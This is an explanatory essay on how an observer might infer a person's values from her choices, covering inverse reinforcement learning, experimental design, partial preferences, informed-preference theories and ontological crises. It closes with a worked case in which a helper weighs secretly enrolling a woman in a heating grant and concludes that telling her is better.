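Researchers can reduce the unknowns by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known. For example, an economist who studies serialised fiction may assume that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero from then on. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. Knowing a person's goal isn't always enough to infer her beliefs. In the tennis study, the economists also had to restrict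 the form that the servers' beliefs could take.

### Choosing situations that reveal more

An observer that can choose what to watch can look for situations in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour. *Bayesian experimental design* ranks possible experiments by their expected information gain:

expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on the woman's taste and on whether she knows about the door. The table shows how much the observer can expect to learn from a single morning.

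| | About her taste | About whether she knew |
|---|---|---|
| Door shut | 0.17 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Door open | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

With the door open, the observer learns three times as much about her taste, but nothing about what she knew before. An observer that wants to learn both should watch her with the door shut first, because she can't forget what she sees once it is open.

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a planning game. The player sees a branching tree with hidden rewards of −4, −2, 2 or 4, loses 1 point for each reward she uncovers, and then chooses a path. Simulated players planned one, two or three steps ahead, and the observer had to work out how many after seeing five rounds.

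In a tree with two levels, all three kinds of player behaved alike, so the observer did no better than guessing and was right one time in three. With five levels, it was right every time in one test. The scores in that test were all multiples of a third, which suggests that the test used only one set of rounds for each kind of player. In a second test, which averaged over randomly simulated data, the observer was right 69% of the time with five levels and 72% with six.

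When the observer also had to infer how many rewards a player could remember, its accuracy in the second kind of test rose from 17% (again chance) for trees with two levels to 88% for trees with five. But deeper trees required more clicks, and shallower ones usually gave more information per click. As with the two cafés, the best setting depended on what the observer had to infer.

These players were simulated, and the observer knew how many points everything was worth. The study shows that the choice of task can determine whether an observer learns anything about how a person plans. Dubey and colleagues didn't try to separate ignorance from preference, which would require tasks where the observer doesn't know the rewards either.

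### Pauses, speech and glances

How a person makes a choice can also be evidence. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 older adults who described how they would walk round a supermarket to buy the ingredients for a dish. A language model turned each transcript into a route, and the researchers matched it with how long the person spoke, how much she said, how often she and the assessor took turns, and how long she paused.

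To test what step-by-step detail adds, researchers simulated two groups of shoppers with different habits of choosing and speaking but similar overall totals. For example, one shopper might take a longer route and describe each part briskly, while another takes a shorter route and describes it slowly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the totals alone scored 0.502 at telling the groups apart. Judging the shoppers' choices step by step scored 0.929, and adding the details of their speech raised this to 0.996.

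The method assumes that everyone has the same goal, so it would treat a shopper who skips an aisle because she dislikes what it sells as someone who chose badly. But pauses could help with the café problem if they show what a person considered. Suppose women who know that the door opens pause beside it on 60% of mornings, and women who don't know pause on 10%. After seeing the woman go to A, the second observer thought there was a 37% chance that she would rather be at B. That chance falls to 20% if she paused at the door first, because she probably considered B and turned it down, and rises to 43% if she didn't pause.

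Evidence that she missed the door still can't raise that figure above 50% if her tastes are unrelated to what she knows. To learn that she likes B, the observer needs to see a choice she made while she knew about both cafés, or to hear it from her.

Glances and memory tests show what a person noticed, but not whether she would have liked it. In the maze experiments, people's reports of what they noticed agreed well with their memories, so asking people can work too. But asking the woman whether she knows that the door opens tells her that it does, so the observer should wait to ask until she has chosen. Asking her what she wants is less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of the questions can change people's answers about their own values, and she can't compare B's coffee with A's if she has never tried B's.

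They also describe a poker hand in which evidence about how a player thinks could show what she wants. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The goals are opposites, but calling makes sense either way. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's behaviour, we could conclude that she wants the money.

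That only works if we know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob. With people, we have to guess. She may look at Bob's face for a long time because she is judging his hand or because she likes his face. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could watch what she does when she knows his cards, but that we would still be making many normative assumptions.

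### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Sceptics can fairly object that every method here relies on a judgment about what counts as a mistake. The open door is a good test only if learning a fact doesn't change a person's tastes. Known goals help only if people really pursue them, and a pause is informative only if it shows that someone was considering an option. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about such judgments. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds when a researcher argued the other side.

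Those who hope to infer values from resource-rational models reply that psychology can supply evidence for the judgments. For example, experiments found that people tended to ignore notches in the mazes, so an observer has reason to expect the same habit where it doesn't know the goal.

Economists can point to successful predictions as well. Rawat and Rust describe field experiments in which a model fitted only to the control group correctly predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. They also describe a test of whether any combination of rewards and costs of attention could explain a person's choices, and an assumption that can fail such a test is not just a matter of taste.

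The theorem and the experiments mostly concern different assumptions. Experiments can test an assumption that affects what a person will do next, such as how easily she forgets a door. They can't test whether she secretly wants the opposite of everything she pursues, because that makes no difference to what she does. The sceptics are right about this, but an observer gives up very little by assuming she doesn't. The examples of disagreement are more worrying, though they concern gambles and explanations of conduct, and people might well disagree more about those than about whether someone missed a door.

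The psychological evidence also depends on assumptions about goals. The maze researchers could call a longer route a mistake only because they knew the goal. It is safe to assume that most participants wanted to reach it, so the reasoning isn't viciously circular. But applying the results to someone's choice of career or medical treatment also requires assuming that people overlook things there in much the same way as in a two-minute game, which no maze experiment can establish.

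Armstrong and Mindermann object that resource rationality, by treating biases as good uses of limited computation in our ancestors' environment, assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case". This is a good objection to inferring people's goals from their evolutionary history. It has less force against researchers who set the goals themselves and measure only how much effort planning takes.

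How much the evidence helps depends partly on how sure an observer needs to be. Skalse and Abate show that assumptions about rewards can be useful without being certain. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a person's reward function belongs to a set of plausible ones, and that the observer's model is good enough for every member of that set. An observer who looks for an answer within the set will then be right at least 95% of the time. Psychology could help justify both the set and the model. However, Skalse and Abate write in their 2024 paper that removing all ambiguity and error will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

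The café is about as narrow as a domain can be, and a friend's remark about the door helps a lot there. A person who doesn't claim government support is a harder case. An observer can check whether she opened the letter, test what she remembers of it and tell her again that she is eligible. Suppose she understands all this and still doesn't apply, because she thinks that accepting the money would be shameful. Ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation. But the letter, the memory test and the mazes don't help the observer decide whether her shame is one of her values or a mistake that keeps her from what she values.

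## Whether people value what their simplified picture leaves out

Asking whether a woman's shame is one of her values or a mistake assumes that she has true values for an observer to find. Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) sets out the standard form of this assumption, in which a person's values are a function V(o) that gives a number to every outcome she cares about. An outcome is a set of complete possible worlds. "Her flat is warm" covers every world in which it is warm, including those where a fund she has never heard of pays for the heating. De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an observer has to predict the rest.

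People who plan with a simplified picture may not always have values about what it leaves out. For example, a woman who has never thought about a certain kind of fund may not have given it any value, high or low.

### A cone the driver overlooks

Formal models of simplification differ on whether a person's plan still counts the value of something she leaves out of her picture. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, its rewards and penalties disappear from her plan, while in Ho and colleagues' model they remain and only the dynamics change. The difference matters for an object that has its own penalty, such as a traffic cone, but not for ice, which has none.

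Suppose a driver's simplified picture leaves out a cone that stands in her way. If leaving it out also removes its penalty from her plan, she drives straight into it. But if leaving it out changes only the dynamics, and the penalty belongs to the square where the cone stands, she steers around that square even though she hasn't thought about the cone.

An observer who uses the wrong version can badly misjudge a driver's values. Suppose he believes that 90% of drivers mind hitting cones, that the other 10% never steer around them, and that half of all drivers overlook one particular cone. He then sees a driver hit it. If overlooking a cone removes its penalty from her plan, half of the drivers who mind would hit it, along with all of those who don't, so there is still an 82% chance that she minds. If the penalty stays in her plan, drivers who mind would hit the cone only by accident, so he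 concludes that she almost certainly doesn't care. Similarly, a walker who passes the end of a street without knowing about its fine view will seem not to care about views.

A modeller can remove the difference by attaching the penalty to hitting a cone instead of to the square. A driver who leaves out the cone then expects no hit, and so no penalty, though her reward function is unchanged. In this form the two models agree, and Banerjee and colleagues call their version "roughly equivalent" to the earlier ones. The question did not arise in the mazes, because their obstacles only blocked the way.

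Both groups also score a plan by what it earns in the real task, where the driver loses 10 points for the cone whether or not they noticed it. That is reasonable in a game, where the designer sets the penalty, but nobody has decided what an unnoticed thing is worth to a real person.

### Values inside a person's own picture

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values depend on the variables in their own models of the world. Most of these are things a person infers and can't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. She wants her friend to be happy, not just to look happy, but she can act only on her own estimate:

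expected value = E[u(X)], with the expectation taken under her model

Here X stands for all the variables in her model and u for how much she values each way they could turn out. Suppose one of the variables is the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to really be happy, but there are no ghosts, so nothing in the world could satisfy or frustrate her wish. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model. Wentworth describes a dilemma for an AI meant to help her: it may predict badly if it uses her model, but a better model may not include the things she cares about.

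People may still value things they don't have in mind. In Wentworth's account, a person fills in parts of her model of the world as she needs them, so she can value the happiness of a stranger she will never think about. Her choices can't show how much she values it, because they don't affect him.

The courtyard café is an easy case by this standard. The woman's picture already contains cafés, doors and coffee, and it is wrong about one door. "Coffee I like" refers to café B's coffee whether or not she knows she can get in.

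Stuart Armstrong's idea of *partial preferences* gives an observer less to go on. In *Partial preferences and models* (2019), he describes someone deciding whether to walk or run home. She compares the two on a few foreground variables, such as how tired she is and how she would look running. Everything else, including the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft, stays in the background. Her preference for running says only that

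running + z is better than walking + z, for every normal background z

If Voyager 2 were about to land on her head, the background would no longer be normal and the comparison would not apply. (Armstrong later replaced this definition with a more general one, a ranking that can leave some pairs of options uncompared.)

The idea of partial preferences suggests a different reading of the woman's walk to café A. She assumes the courtyard is shut and, on that assumption, prefers A to going without coffee. She may never have compared A with B. If so, an observer who asks which she "really" prefers is asking about a comparison she hasn't made.

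One way to find out whether a person values something her simplified picture leaves out is to get her to form a judgment about it. *Simple and composite partial preferences* proposes "one-step hypotheticals", brief descriptions of a situation that lead a person to picture it and form a preference. A commenter on *One step hypotheticals* asks whether such questions reveal a hidden preference or force a choice that the person then sticks to in order to stay consistent. If they often force a choice, the observer is helping to create the values it reports.

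Rane and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind, that a person's concepts determine what she is "capable of valuing", so someone without the concept of a bike lane can't want to stay out of one. But their mathematical model doesn't depend on this claim. It gives each walker one reward function, and her construal affects only which routes she thinks are open, so Alice values the bakery just as much whether or not she notices the unlocked buildings. To support the claim, an experiment would have to show that learning a concept changes what people want, not only how they pursue it.

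### What she would want if she knew

Many philosophers and economists would say that the woman's present picture doesn't settle what is good for her. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's *actual preferences* from his *informed preferences*, which are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he thinks it is better than medicine A. B won't work, so his informed preference is for A.

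Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable. Otherwise he defers to the person's considered judgment. If a drug addict weighs the facts carefully and decides that he is better off not breaking the habit, Harsanyi accepts that as the addict's informed preference.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Harsanyi, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the many who hold that a person's good depends on informed desires. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller choosing between milk and water. Whatever he believes, water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse.

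One difficulty is that information can change a person too much. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines a labourer whose fully informed self has learned the joy of proving theorems and would like a hard mathematical problem, which would be no use to the labourer. Railton's solution is to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want, as an adviser might.

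Shemmer objects that the adviser then needs some standard for giving advice. The adviser, who is the person's informed self, might not care about her actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which is what the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer proposes a weaker condition, that the adviser must be able to justify the advice to the person herself or to someone she has good reason to trust. But he argues that even with this condition, the theory doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

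David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. It makes sense to change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. For example, a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream has her cleanse her palate between flavours, and its designer doesn't need a view about which flavour she should prefer. This seems a good answer for coffee and ice cream, where tasting more or less settles the matter. It is less convincing where the order in which someone learns the facts affects what she ends up wanting.

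Connie Rosati and Sobel have also argued that nobody could be fully informed. As Shemmer explains it, a person would have to know how each possible life feels to someone living it, and some of these points of view exclude one another. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the whole approach unworkable. The objection matters less for an observer, because the question is usually what a person would want if she knew two or three more facts. The observer still has to judge which facts are relevant, and can't check the answer by watching her. Harsanyi says that informed preferences are theoretical constructs.

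### Carrying a value over to a new picture

Ron wants to get well both before and after he learns which medicine works, so the new fact doesn't change his goal. Other discoveries convince people that the thing their goal was about doesn't exist. *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild her goals to fit a different view of the world. If she still wants anything from prayer, it isn't a corrected version of her old wish.

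The term comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, who tried to turn the rebuilding into a calculation. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method finds the probability φ(o | s) that each new state s corresponds to each old state o, and averages the old values:

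U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o)

A computer searches for the φ that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about where a step leads and what the agent will see. In the best of ten runs, the two end squares matched the old ends, the second and fourth squares matched the old second and third, and the middle square was split about evenly between those two. As hoped, the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

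The answer is less obvious if the agent wanted to stand in the third square of the old four-square corridor. In the new corridor, the same φ gives the fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The agent should stand in the fourth square if it wanted to be one step from the right end, but in the middle square if it wanted to be two steps from the left end. These were the same square in the old corridor, so the agent's behavior there couldn't show which it wanted.

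De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values, since they face such crises too. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says things will go "hideously wrong" if an AI system's model of the world improves while its goals keep their old definitions.

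### An aid scheme she has never heard of

Suppose a woman heats one room of her flat and wears her coat in the others. A public scheme would pay £60 a month towards her heating, but she hasn't applied because she has never heard of it. She once turned down money from her brother because she doesn't like to live on charity.

On all of these views, her failure to apply is no evidence that she doesn't want the money. Her coat suggests that she wants to be warm, and the scheme doesn't change that, so an observer who concluded that she likes the cold would be wrong on any account of values. The views differ on whether she already has an attitude to the grant itself.

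Her old picture contains money she has earned and money from charity, and the grant is not quite either. Suppose heating is worth 10 to her if she pays for it with earned money and −4 if charity pays for it, and going without is worth 0. Under de Blanc's formula, heating paid for with the grant is worth 3 if the grant counts as half earned money and half charity, but −1.2 if it counts as four-fifths charity. His method would choose these weights by matching predictions, but the radiator gets equally warm either way, so predictions about its warmth can't settle them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, and "charity" seems to be a good example.

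An observer that assumes she has a reward function over the whole world will treat her attitude to the grant as an unknown number and estimate it. Suppose it finds a 70% chance that the grant is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −4. If a helper enrols her without telling her, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8. If the helper tells her instead, she can refuse a grant she doesn't want, and the expected benefit rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. But if she has to fill in a form to accept, and doing so is as unpleasant as losing 2 points, the expected benefit of telling her falls to 0.7 × (10 − 2) = 5.6, and the helper should enrol her in secret.

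Someone who accepts Armstrong's partial preferences would reject that calculation. Until she has thought about the grant, she may have no preference about it for the 70% to describe, so the observer should record what she thinks of warmth and charity and leave the grant unranked. The helper should tell her about the grant but word it carefully, because "support that your taxes have paid for" and "help for people who can't manage" could each produce an answer that she then sticks to. A plain account of who pays, who qualifies and what she would receive is safer, because it lets her decide for herself what kind of money this is.

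On Harsanyi's account, the 70% is about what she would want if she knew about the scheme. The observer can improve the estimate by looking at what similar people did once they heard of it. Harsanyi's definition alone doesn't rule out secret enrolment, since a correct guess would give her what she would have wanted. Secret enrolment is harder to defend if Shemmer's condition on advice is extended to a helper's actions, because the helper would then have to explain to her, or to someone she trusts, why it was better not to ask.

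Telling her is the best policy in practice, even for a helper who believes in the fixed reward function. The case for secrecy depended on a 70% estimate that nobody could check and on a form that the helper could just fill in with her.

She may still refuse the money out of shame. If she is ashamed because she wrongly thinks it comes out of a poorer neighbour's allowance, the helper should tell her it doesn't. If she knows how the scheme works, has thought it over and still doesn't want the money, Harsanyi would treat her refusal as an informed preference, like the addict's considered decision. The observer should then record that she wants a warm flat but not if she has to take this money to get it, and the helper should stop asking.
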